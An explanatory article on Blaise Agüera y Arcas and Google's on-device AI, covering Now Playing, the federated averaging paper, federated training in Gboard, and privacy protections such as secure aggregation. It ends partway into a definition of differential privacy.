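# Blaise Agüera y Arcas, federated learning and on-device AI at Google

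## Agüera y Arcas's group and AI that runs on the phone

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (born 1975) is an American AI researcher and software engineer at Google. He studied physics at Princeton and founded Seadragon, which made software for zooming through very large images. He sold the company to Microsoft in 2006 and was the architect of Bing Maps and Bing Mobile there. He left for Google in December 2013 and built a research group that focused on machine learning for phones and other small devices. The group had 200 to 300 people by July 2017, when the South African magazine TechSmart (2017) covered his talk in Johannesburg. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he is now chief technology officer of Technology & Society at Google and the founder of Paradigms of Intelligence, which does basic research on neural computing and artificial life.

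His work on phones is based on two ideas. On-device inference means running a trained model on the phone, without sending the input to a server. Federated learning means training a shared model on data that stays on many devices, which send back only changes to the model. Federated learning addresses a problem that on-device inference creates, but the problem is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a model learns and runs.

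### Training and inference

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo. The formula multiplies and adds these numbers, layer by layer, to produce an output, such as the probability that the photo contains a dog. Well-known image-recognition networks of the mid-2010s had from a few million parameters, in the most compact designs, to more than a hundred million.

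Training is the search for good parameters. It needs examples with known answers and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises if that parameter goes up a little. Each parameter then moves a short way against its slope:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

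Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. For example, a network with one parameter might predict $w$ times its input. If it is trained on one example with input 2 and correct answer 6, the loss is $(2w-6)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter rises to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. Another step brings the parameter to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. Real training repeatedly updates millions or billions of parameters at once in the same way, using a very large number of examples.

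Inference comes after training. A new input goes through the formula once, and the parameters stay fixed. This takes far less computation than training and needs only the finished parameters, not the training examples. A company can therefore train a model in a data center and put a copy on every phone it sells.

### Why the phone, and what it costs

In the older arrangement, inference also ran in the data center. The phone sent a photo or recording to a server, which ran the model and returned the answer. Agüera y Arcas told TechSmart that moving the model to the phone improved privacy, sped up responses and removed the need for a stable internet connection. He made the same case to Pixel buyers a year later. *Pixel 3 and on-device AI* (Agüera y Arcas, 2018) gives the example of Call Screen, which answers unknown callers and transcribes their words as they speak. The speech recognition runs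 on the phone, so only the owner receives the audio and transcript.

Another reason is commercial. Trystan Upstill, who led an Android engineering team, told McHugh-Johnson (2024), in *Ask a Techspert*, that an app developer pays nothing for a model that runs on the customer's own chip. Privacy looks like the most durable of these reasons, because better networks and cheaper servers weaken the others, but a server still has to receive the input.

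Chowdhery, in *From Cloud to Edge*, a set of slides from Google's Brain research team, lists the obstacles to running AI on a phone as limited memory, the need to use little energy, and limited computing power. Some jobs will never fit on a phone. Upstill's example was web search, since no phone can hold an index of the whole web. But the range of jobs that do fit has grown quickly. Upstill recalled that running a large language model on a phone first struck the team as "kind of a joke", something for 2026 perhaps. Google shipped one, Gemini Nano, on the Pixel 8 Pro in December 2023, and by mid-2026 it was showing a newer model, Gemma 4 E2B, running offline on the Pixel 10's AI processor.

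In 2017 the budget was much tighter, and one feature from that year shows what engineers had to do to live within it.

### Now Playing, step by step

Now Playing, which Google launched on the Pixel 2, identifies songs playing nearby and shows their names on the phone's lock screen without the owner asking. Agüera y Arcas, Gfeller and colleagues (2017) describe the design in *Now Playing*. Agüera y Arcas is listed first of eleven authors, but the list is alphabetical, so his position doesn't show whether he led the work.

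Music can start at any time, but a phone that analyzed sound all day would soon drain its battery. The team therefore used two neural networks on two different chips. A tiny one runs constantly and detects only whether music is playing. A larger one, which identifies the song, runs only when the tiny one detects music.

The music detector runs on the digital signal processor, a small chip that draws very little power. Software reduces the sound to 32 numbers every hundredth of a second, each giving the loudness of one frequency band. The network processes about four and a half seconds of this data at a time. Each of its six main layers halves the number of time steps, and the network outputs a new probability of music every 640 milliseconds. It has only 8,000 parameters and fits in less than 10 kilobytes. Because a single output is unreliable, the system averages the outputs over a few seconds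 and waits for several high ones in a row before it wakes the main processor and sends it a stretch of audio.

The larger network, the fingerprinter, then turns that audio into a short series of fingerprints, each a list of 96 numbers. Eight seconds of sound make seven overlapping two-second clips, each starting a second after the last, and each clip gets its own fingerprint (Lyon, 2018, *Google’s Next Generation Music Recognition*). The distance between fingerprints is meaningful, but the individual numbers are not.

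The team trained the network to make those distances useful with a triplet loss, which compares three clips at a time. Two of them, $a$ and $p$, come from the same moment of the same song, and the third, $n$, comes from somewhere else. In its usual form the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + m\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two fingerprints and $m$ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero only when the matching pair is closer together than the mismatched pair by at least that margin. "The same moment" was a strict condition, since the two clips had to start within a few hundred milliseconds of each other. A fingerprint therefore marks a place in a song, and this is what makes it possible to match a whole sequence. The training clips were noisy recordings lined up against the clean originals, so the network learned to ignore chatter and traffic.

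The phone holds a database of fingerprints that Google made by running popular songs through the same network. Matching happens in two passes:

- The first pass is fast and rough. For each of the seven fingerprints, the phone looks up its nearest neighbors, searching only the most promising parts of the database, about 2% of the total. Songs that turn up several times become candidates.
- The second pass is slow and careful. The phone fetches the full run of fingerprints for each candidate, compares it with the recording second by second and adds up the similarities. The score also allows for how crowded the database is around each fingerprint, since a near match means less where many songs lie close together.

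Lyon notes that each fingerprint alone produces many false matches, but that a wrong song will resemble only one or two of the seven clips, while the right song should resemble all of them.

All of this has to fit in the phone's storage. At ordinary precision, a fingerprint takes 384 bytes. The team compressed it to roughly 12 bytes, so a four-minute song takes just under 3 kilobytes and 10,000 songs take about 30 megabytes. The database held tens of thousands of songs. According to VentureBeat's *How Google's Pixel 2 Now Playing song identification works*, each country had its own catalog, and the phone replaced the most outdated part of it every week over Wi-Fi.

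The paper gives no single figure for how often the phone names the right song. It plots accuracy curves for fingerprints of 64, 96 and 128 numbers, which the team tested on 20,000 eight-second clips from 10,000 songs. The two longer fingerprints were clearly more accurate than the shortest, but 128 numbers worked only slightly better than 96, so the team chose 96 and saved about 30% of the space. The only accuracy figure in the text is for the music detector, which detected 75.5% of the music passages in a 450-hour test, with about one false alarm per 20 minutes of non-silent sound. The test was harder than it looks because some of the music was too quiet for a person to hear.

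The detector adds a little under 0.4 milliamps to the phone's standby current, or about 9.6 milliamp-hours over a day. The main processor wakes about 100 times a day and uses 0.139 milliamp-hours each time, which adds 13.9 milliamp-hours. The daily total is 23.5 milliamp-hours, about 0.9% of the Pixel 2's battery. The small detector keeps the total low by limiting how often the main processor wakes. If the processor woke every eight seconds all day, using the same amount of charge each time, it would use about 1,500 milliamp-hours, more than half the battery.

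Working under these limits unexpectedly produced a recognizer that, Lyon reports, "greatly exceeded" both the accuracy and the efficiency of Google's existing server system, which predated the wide use of deep neural networks. Google then rebuilt the server system with the phone's technology, using a network four times as large as the phone's and twice as many fingerprints per second to cover about a thousand times as many songs.

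In 2017, the whole Now Playing system could run in airplane mode, and neither audio nor fingerprints left the phone. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google is finally undoing this annoying Now Playing downgrade on Pixels* that it became a standalone app earlier in 2026. According to Google's help page *Find out what music is playing near you*, the phone still checks its own database first, but if it finds no match, the app may send a fingerprint (never the raw audio) to Google's servers to search millions more songs.

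### Which products were his group's

Now Playing is the on-device feature most firmly linked to Agüera y Arcas, because his name is on the paper. The evidence linking him to the other products is weaker and varies a good deal among them.

After Now Playing, MobileNets and Coral have the strongest evidence linking them to Agüera y Arcas's group. MobileNets are compact image-recognition networks that Google released as open source in June 2017. They save arithmetic by splitting each filtering step into two simpler ones, as the music detector also does. Coral, which Google announced in March 2019, is a line of small circuit boards with a Google chip for running neural networks. GESDA's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2024), a biography from a Geneva science foundation, credits both to his team. Informa's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, a speaker page for a July 2021 event, does so in almost the same words.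 The shared wording suggests that both organizations printed a text he or his office supplied, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The credit is believable, but it goes to an organization of hundreds of people and leaves his own part in the engineering unclear.

The Clips camera, which went on sale in February 2018, used on-device networks to choose when to record. Agüera y Arcas counts it as his group's project. He is the only source for this, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

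Live Caption, which puts subtitles on speech playing on the phone, is less clearly tied to his group. In a 2022 Carnegie Council interview, *AI, Movable Type, & Federated Learning, avec Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he said that much of "our work" had gone into putting models into Pixel phones and Android, and he named Live Caption, Live Translate and Voice Access as examples. "Our" might mean his group or Google. Recorder, the Pixel app that transcribes what it records, has the weakest link, since he only lists Google's December 2019 article about it among his own news. His group may well have contributed to Live Caption and Recorder, but these sources don't show that it led either one. The same caution applies to Call Screen and the Pixel 3's camera features. He wrote the public announcement, which doesn't show that his group built them.

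### A model that stays as it shipped

None of these features improves with use, because inference doesn't change a model's parameters. A phone that has identified a thousand songs is no better at it than it was on the first day. When inference ran on servers, engineers could study the inputs, find the failures and train the model on them. They can't do that when the inputs stay private on the phone.

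Now Playing can recognize only the songs in its database, so Google's engineers soon needed to know which songs people heard, but they had designed the system so that they could not find out. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) describes the solution. Phones whose owners had agreed to share diagnostic data calculated how often they had recognized each song. Several hundred phones at a time then sent in their results under encryption that let the server read only the combined total. The first round of corrections to the database raised song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

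That was a real gain, but it came from a better list of songs. The neural network's parameters had not changed, and counting cannot improve them. Carnegie Council quotes Agüera y Arcas on the wider aim, which is that models that run locally should also be able to "self-improve" without sending usage data to a server. His example for TechSmart was text selection. Someone taps an address, the phone highlights half of it, and the person drags the marker to include the rest. The correction is a good training example because it pairs an input with the right answer, and phones produce such examples all day. But gradient descent needs the example and the parameters in the same place, so the training has to happen on the phone unless the correction is sent to the data center, which gives up the privacy the design was meant to protect.

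## The 2017 paper on federated averaging

A phone could train a network on its owner's corrections, but one person makes too few to train it well. Thousands of people together make enough. Brendan McMahan, Eider Moore, Daniel Ramage, Seth Hampson and Blaise Agüera y Arcas introduced and named federated learning for this purpose in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They posted a first version online in February 2016 and published the paper at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, in 2017.

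### The problem

Engineers had been splitting training across machines in data centers for years. There they could shuffle the data, give every machine an equal share and connect the machines with fast cables. None of that holds for phones. People type and photograph different things, so no phone's examples represent the whole population. Such data are called non-IID, meaning they are not "independent and identically distributed", as shuffled data roughly are. The data are also unbalanced, because some people use their phones far more than others. There may be millions of phones with a few examples each, and their connections are slow and unreliable.

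The aim is still a single model that fits everyone's data. Suppose $K$ clients hold $n$ examples in total, of which client $k$ holds $n_k$, and let $F_k(w)$ be the model's average loss on client $k$'s examples. Training should minimize

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

With these weights, $f$ is the average loss over all $n$ examples, the same quantity that training on all of them in a data center would minimize. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100.

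The gradient of $f$ is the same weighted average of the clients' gradients, and the paper's baseline method, FedSGD, follows from this. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only part of the data.) The server sends out the model, each client computes one gradient on its own data, and the server averages the gradients and takes one step. FedSGD works, but each step requires a full exchange between the server and the phones, and training a network takes many steps. McMahan and colleagues cite an earlier network that took 50,000 steps to learn to read handwritten digits.

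### Federated averaging, step by step

Federated averaging (FedAvg) gets more out of each exchange by having the phones do more work between exchanges. It has three settings. $C$ is the fraction of clients that take part in a round, $E$ is the number of passes each client makes over its own data, and $B$ is the number of examples in each batch, the group of examples a client uses for one step. A round goes like this:

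1. The server picks $C \cdot K$ clients at random (at least one) and sends them the current model.
2. Each client splits its examples into batches of size $B$.
3. The client takes one gradient step for each batch, using the loss on that batch alone, and goes through all its batches $E$ times.
4. The client sends the resulting model, $w^k_{t+1}$, back to the server.
5. The server averages the models it receives, weighting each by its client's number of examples:

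$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps per round. If the batch is the client's whole dataset and $E$ is 1, the client takes a single step, and averaging the one-step models gives the same result as one step along the averaged gradient. This case is FedSGD, which is one end of the FedAvg family. At the other end, every client trains to completion and the server averages once. Earlier theory had shown that this can produce a model no better than one trained on a single client's data.

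The denominator $m_t$ counts only the examples of clients that took part. Early versions of the paper mistakenly summed over all $K$ clients, which the online text, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016), corrects. If a tenth of the clients took part and the server still divided by $n$, the weights would add up to about 0.1, and each round of averaging would shrink the model to about a tenth of its proper size. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that Google deployed. Each client sends only the change to the model, multiplied by a weight based on how much data it has, along with the weight itself. The server adds up the changes and divides by the total weight of the clients that reported. This gives the same average, and changes compress better than whole models.

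### Why local steps help, and how they mislead

In a simple example, the model is a single number, $w$, which starts at 0 and is trained with a step size of 0.5. Client A has 100 examples and the loss $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, which is lowest at $w=2$. Client B has 300 examples and the loss $\tfrac12(w-6)^2$, which is lowest at $w=6$. The joint optimum is the average of these two values, weighted by number of examples, which is $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot 6 = 5$.

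The slope of $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$ is $w-a$, so each step covers half the remaining distance to $a$. After one local step, A is at 1 and B is at 3, and the server's average is 2.5. After two local steps, they are at 1.5 and 4.5, and the average is 3.75. FedSGD needs two rounds to reach 3.75. With unlimited local training, A would finish at 2 and B at 6, and the server would reach the joint optimum of 5 in one round.

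That works only because the two losses are equally steep. Suppose A's loss triples to $\tfrac32(w-2)^2$. The best value for A alone is still 2, but the loss from missing it is three times as large, so A's 100 examples now count as much as B's 300 and the joint optimum moves to 4. With unlimited local training, A still finishes at 2 and B at 6, so the average is still 5. More rounds don't help, since the clients would start from 5 and finish at 2 and 6 again. FedSGD goes from 0 to 3, then to 3.75, and converges to 4.

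Too little local work wastes rounds, but too much can make training converge to the wrong model. The limit depends on how different the clients are, which the server can't measure directly.

Averaging neural networks is also difficult because the midpoint between two good models can have a high loss. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two small digit-reading networks, each on a separate set of 600 images, and then averaging their parameters. When the networks had started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In each round of FedAvg, all clients start from the same parameters, which the server has just sent them. The experiment covered only small networks and is not a proof, but without its result there would be little reason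 to expect FedAvg to work.

### The experiments

The authors trained more than 2,000 models to see how many rounds FedAvg saves. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. Each FedAvg figure is the lowest the authors reported with a tenth of the clients taking part per round, except in the last row, where the share was much smaller.

| Task | How the data were divided | Target | Baseline | FedAvg |
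|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Shuffled | 99% | 626 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | About two digits per client | 99% | 483 | 173 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | Shuffled | 54% | 2,488 | 192 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | By speaking role | 54% | 3,906 | 41 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Shuffled | 85% | 99,000 | 2,000 |
| Next word in social media posts | By author | 10.5% | 820 | 35 |

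The baseline is FedSGD except for CIFAR-10, where it is ordinary SGD with each step counted as a round. This exaggerates FedAvg's advantage on CIFAR-10, since nobody would train on phones that way. A fairer comparison is with FedSGD at the lower target of 82% accuracy, which FedSGD reached in 6,600 rounds and FedAvg in 630.

The authors divided 60,000 digit images among 100 clients and used ten clients per round in most runs. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with about 1.7 million parameters. To make the data non-IID, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had images of only two of the ten digits. They called this division "pathological" and meant it as a stress test.

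FedAvg still worked on the sorted digits, but with a much smaller gain than on the shuffled digits. Three of the eight FedAvg settings tested on the sorted digits were slower than FedSGD, and the slowest took 1,000 rounds, compared with 483 for FedSGD. The fastest took 173 rounds, but each client made 20 passes over its data per round. That came to 3,460 passes per client slot, about seven times as many as FedSGD needed. On the shuffled digits, the same setting needed 360 passes, compared with 626 for FedSGD, so it saved both communication and computing.

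On shuffled digits, adding more clients per round helped less than adding local work. With five local passes and batches of 10, one client per round took 50 rounds to reach the target accuracy, ten clients took 18 and all 100 took 16. More clients helped much more on sorted digits, where the same three settings took 956, 206 and 97 rounds. FedAvg also ended up slightly more accurate, reaching 99.44% after 300 rounds, while FedSGD stalled at 99.22%. The paper conjectures that averaging keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

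The Shakespeare test is closer to real use. Each of 1,146 speaking roles became a client, some with far more lines than others, and the network had to predict the next character. The researchers trained it on the first 80% of each role's lines and tested it on the rest. Surprisingly, FedAvg learned much faster from the roles than from the same text shuffled into equal shares, taking 41 rounds instead of 192. The researchers suggest that the biggest roles hold enough text to make long local training worthwhile, which seems plausible, though they didn't test it separately. Whatever the reason, non-IID data are not always a handicap, and the test with sorted digits is a poor guide to how much they hurt in practice.

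The danger in the worked example appeared most clearly in the Shakespeare experiments, where training stalled or got worse with very large numbers of local passes. The digit network did not have this problem. McMahan and colleagues suggested reducing the local work as training nears its end, an idea that *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (2023) develops.

The largest experiment used 10 million public posts from a social network. Each author counted as one client, which gave more than 500,000 clients, and 200 took part in each round. The network had about 5 million parameters and predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000. FedAvg reached an accuracy of 10.5% in 35 rounds, so at most 7,000 clients, under 2% of the total, had contributed to training. This was a strict test, because it counted only cases where the network's first guess was exactly right,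 on posts by people whose writing was not in the training data.

These results are good evidence that local steps reduce the number of rounds needed, but weaker evidence about what a phone company would experience. Every client was simulated, and each chosen client finished its work, whereas real phones lose their connection or run low on battery. For most settings, the authors typically tried 11 to 13 step sizes and reported the best result. The table excludes the rounds spent on that search, which would take considerable resources on real phones.

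### What later research kept and changed

Three years later, in *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) proved that the problem in the worked example is general. When clients' data differ, their local steps drift toward their own optima, and FedAvg performs worse. They correct each local step using the gap between the client's usual direction and the average direction of all clients. In the example with A's tripled loss, the slopes at the joint optimum of 4 are 6 for A and −2 for B, and their weighted average is zero. The corrected slope is zero for both clients, so they stay at 4. The method needs fewer rounds than FedAvg, and differences between clients don't slow it down. But each client has to store its correction from one round to the next, which is awkward when a phone may take part only once.

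In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google's own retrospective, Daly, Eichner and colleagues count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use. The main change is that the server now often treats the average change as if it were a gradient, rather than simply adopting the average. It feeds this gradient to a more sophisticated optimizer, such as one that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Daly and colleagues report that this helps significantly on language tasks.

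In the retrospective, Daly and colleagues write that the main bottleneck for large models is now the phone's memory and computing power, whereas the 2017 paper started from the premise that communication is the main constraint. They put the practical limit for training across phones at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, only two to four times the size of the 2017 next-word network. Language models have meanwhile grown to hundreds of billions of parameters.

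### Who invented federated learning

Google Research says in its current biography of Agüera y Arcas that he "invented Federated Learning". CARTA, a San Diego research center on human origins, calls it one of his team's technical contributions in an older biography. He also credited his team in the 2022 interview with Carnegie Council, calling federated learning probably the most important thing "my team has done, that we have invented".

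Much of the idea was older than the paper. In *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron* (2010), McDonald, Hall and Mann had machines train separately on their own shares of the data, averaged the results and repeated the process. Their method was close to FedAvg, but it used a simpler kind of model and ran in a data center. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov had participants train a shared neural network on private data by exchanging selected parameter changes. Their work didn't deal with the unbalanced, non-IID data that phones produce.

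The closest predecessor came from inside Google. *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and Ramage, 2015) appeared in November 2015, three months before the first version of the FedAvg paper. It described nearly the whole problem: a huge number of phones, a little data on each, no phone representative of the rest, and a need to limit communication. It also proposed an algorithm, though for simpler models than neural networks. Agüera y Arcas was not an author. The FedAvg paper added a very simple method that worked on neural networks, a broad set of experiments and the name "federated learning".

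Agüera y Arcas is the last of that paper's five authors, and McMahan is the first. The order isn't alphabetical. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is often the head of the group. McMahan and Ramage (2017) signed *Federated Learning*, the April 2017 post in which Google announced the technology, and thanked 25 people. Agüera y Arcas is first on that list, probably because it is almost alphabetical.

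The best evidence that Agüera y Arcas contributed to the idea itself is a patent, *Systems and methods of distributed optimization* (McMahan, Konečný and colleagues, 2019). Google applied for it on February 17, 2016, the day the paper first appeared online. The patent covers building a shared model from updates that users' devices compute, and it names five inventors: McMahan, Konečný, Moore, Ramage and Agüera y Arcas. A follow-up patent with the same title (Aguera-Arcas, Konečný and colleagues, 2021) names the same five. Under US law, an inventor must have helped conceive the invention, so funding or managing the work is not enough. However, companies don't always apply that rule strictly, and a list of inventors doesn't show who thought of what.

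Colleagues' accounts offer little evidence of what Agüera y Arcas contributed. In the thesis *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning*, Konečný (2017) thanks McMahan and Agüera y Arcas for their "trust and support" during internships at Google. That fits a leader who backed the project early, but it doesn't mention a technical contribution. A later paper, *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2020), adds little. It describes how engineers can find faults in data they can't inspect by training a model to produce similar examples. Citations usually list Agüera y Arcas as its last author, but Google Research's staff page *Daniel Ramage*, which omits most of the paper's authors, doesn't confirm this.

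Saying that Agüera y Arcas "invented" federated learning, without mentioning anyone else, overstates his role. He was a named co-inventor and led the group that did the work, but McMahan, Ramage and Konečný had already published a description of the problem without him, and no public account shows which part of the solution was his. He argued against this way of telling history himself in the Carnegie Council interview, where he said, speaking of Gutenberg and Edison, that "there is never just one big invention" and that the lone great inventor is a myth people construct afterward.

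## Federated learning in Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, was an early test of federated learning on real phones after the simulations in the 2017 paper. Google announced a trial in April 2017, and by 2018 the app had more than a billion installs. A keyboard suits federated learning well because what people type is private and they label the data themselves by choosing or ignoring each suggestion.

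Other people at Google did most of the published work on the keyboard. McMahan and Ramage co-wrote many of the papers described below, but Agüera y Arcas did not co-write any of those on Gboard or the one on secure aggregation. He did co-write a 2021 guide to federated optimization, a general work on training methods with a long list of authors.

### A training round on the phone

The trial concerned search suggestions. Someone who typed "Let's eat at Charlie's" might see an offer to search for restaurants of that name. A model trained on servers proposed the searches, and federated learning trained a second, smaller model to decide which ones were worth showing. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, describe how a round worked:

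1. Each time the keyboard showed a suggestion, the phone saved a record of the circumstances, such as the time of day and how often the owner had clicked before, and of whether the owner clicked this time. The records stayed in a small database on the phone and expired after a set period.
2. The phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on free wireless, which usually meant at night. It also needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory. If any of the first three conditions changed, training stopped.
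3. A phone that qualified contacted the server and named the model it could help train, but not its owner. The server aimed for 100 phones and would start with 80. It sent each one the current model and instructions.
4. The phone trained the model on its records and uploaded the update, along with a few statistics such as the loss.
5. The server averaged the updates into a new model. If fewer than 80% of the phones reported within two minutes, it abandoned the round.

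The engineers couldn't look at the training examples, so they developed the model on invented data and a few donated examples. During training, phones also tested the latest version on their own records. Afterward the engineers read the model's parameters, which was practical because the model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability. One input had zero weight over most of its range, which showed they had set the range too wide.

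According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, a training task can run on phones only after its code has passed peer review and its tests have passed in simulation. In those tests, the task must stay within safe memory limits and work on every software version it supports. After training, the model goes to a sample of users, and engineers compare these users' behavior with that of users who still have the old model.

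The first search-suggestion model raised the share of suggestions that people clicked by 14.5%, less than the 17.4% measured during training. It did this by showing fewer suggestions, and total clicks fell to 77% of their original level. The third version raised the share by 51%, with total clicks at 82% of their original level.

Yang and colleagues suspect the shortfall arose because the phones that trained the model differed from those that used it. Phones with little memory received the model but never trained it. The time of day also mattered, with the model's loss rising every day and falling every night. During the day in North America, few phones there were charging, and many of the phones that qualified for training were in and around India, where it was night and where phones often come set to US English.

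### Predicting the next word

The following project was a network that suggests the next word. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) compares two copies of the same design, one trained on phones and one on servers. The network had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The federated copy trained for 3,000 rounds over four to five days, with 100 to 500 phones per round. It learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones. The server copy learned from 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. Both replaced an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences.

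| Model | First guess correct, on text stored on phones | First guess correct, live | Suggestions clicked, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 12.5% | 5.24% | 2.13% |
| Network trained on servers | 15.0% | 5.76% | 2.36% |
| Network trained on phones | 15.8% | 5.82% | 2.35% |

The live scores are lower partly because they count occasions when someone opened the keyboard and typed nothing. The two networks performed almost equally well with real users. The phone-trained network's small lead in accuracy may come more from its data than from its training method, since the server-trained network's text snippets were cut short and came only from Google's own apps. The two networks also used different optimizers. Still, Google had wanted to know whether it could stop collecting people's typing without making the keyboard worse, and the results showed that it could.

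By early 2019 the system was handling about 10 million phones a day across several applications, with up to 10,000 taking part at once. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server invited 30% more than it needed. Training the next-word network on phones took about seven times as long as in a data center.

### What an update gives away

The text stays on the phone, but the phone computes the update from it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google had already noted in 2017, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, that an update can sometimes reveal individual words a person has typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed how easily this can happen with Gboard's network, which they extracted from the app.

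The attack uses the network's last layer, which has one parameter per vocabulary word, called a bias, that makes the word more or less likely as a prediction. For a single prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to the bias of word $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gave that word, and $y_k$ is 1 if the person typed it and 0 if not. The slope is negative for the typed word and positive for every other word. Training moves each parameter against its slope, so the typed word's bias goes up and all the others go down. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can subtract one from the other and read off the words. When Suliman and Leith trained the network on "learning online is not so private", exactly six of about 9,500 biases moved in the direction of a typed word, and they belonged to the six words of the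 sentence.

This gives the words but not their order. To find the order, the attacker has the updated model write sentences using only the recovered words, starting from each word in turn. The attacker then keeps the sentences whose probability rose most from the old model to the updated one, since the phone probably trained on those.

Suliman and Leith tested both steps on sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages. Word recovery stayed accurate regardless of set size, batch size or the number of passes over the data. Adding random noise on the phone gave limited protection. In one test with noise, only about 300 of the roughly 600 words the attack returned were real, but a simple cutoff removed most of the false ones because the real words' biases had moved furthest. Sentence reconstruction failed only when the noise was strong enough to ruin the model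 too.

The word-recovery result is convincing because it follows from how such networks learn. The evidence that whole sentences can be recovered is weaker. The reconstructions improved as the phone made more passes over its data, from 50 to 1,000, whereas Gboard's figures from 2018 imply about one pass over about 400 sentences. Suliman and Leith could sometimes reconstruct sentences well from one pass by amplifying the update. They never recovered names or slang outside the vocabulary.

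The attack also assumes a server that follows the rules but examines each phone's update separately. Google says in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) that its service combines updates immediately, without logging them or letting anyone see them individually. That may well be true, but phone owners had no way to check it.

### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server never receives a phone's update in readable form, so users don't have to rely on Google not to look at it. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the updates are summed.

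Suppose phones A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 1. The masks are 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. The phones send:

- A: 4 + 10 + 3 = 17
- B: 7 − 10 + 5 = 2
- C: 1 − 3 − 5 = −7

The server adds 17, 2 and −7 and gets 12, the same total as 4 + 7 + 1. In the real protocol the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range and reveals nothing by itself. Each of the millions of numbers in an update needs its own mask, but a pair of phones only has to agree on one short secret, which both expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers.

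If phone C drops out after A and B have sent their values, the server's total is 19 instead of 11, because C never subtracted its masks of 3 and 5. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each phone split its secret key into pieces beforehand and give one piece to each of the others. If enough of the remaining phones send their pieces of C's key, the server can rebuild it, calculate the missing 8 and subtract it.

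This is unsafe if C was only slow, because the server can add the 8 back to C's late −7 and recover C's value, 1. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask of its own and splits that into pieces as well. The other phones reveal either the pieces of a phone's key or the pieces of its second mask, but never both.

In the cases that Bonawitz and colleagues measured, phones sent at most about twice as much data with the protocol as without it. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of phones, so in 2019 Google ran the protocol in groups of at most a few hundred phones and then added the group totals without it.

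The protection this gives depends on who the attacker is. An employee or intruder who can read the server's memory learns only totals. But a dishonest server operator could invent every phone in a group except one, then subtract the invented values from the total to find the real phone's values. Preventing this requires a trustworthy registry of phones' identities, and Suliman and Leith object that Google would run the registry too. They are right that the protocol can't protect people if Google is determined to cheat, though snooping and break-ins seem more likely.

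Google was slow to put secure aggregation into the keyboard. McMahan and Ramage promised it for the "near future" in April 2017, but the search-suggestion models of 2018 didn't use it. By 2020 Google was using the same kind of encryption for Now Playing's song counts, but Suliman and Leith reported in 2022 that Gboard still didn't use it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first Gboard language model trained with secure aggregation launched in June 2023. By then Google had also launched a much smaller model trained with it, which has about 1,000 parameters and helps decide when to correct a keystroke.

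### Differential privacy

The finished model can still reveal private information even when the updates are hidden. Every user receives the model, and if it has memorized one person's address, it could suggest that address to strangers. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one person's data.

Let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one of them lacks everything a certain person typed. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

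$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

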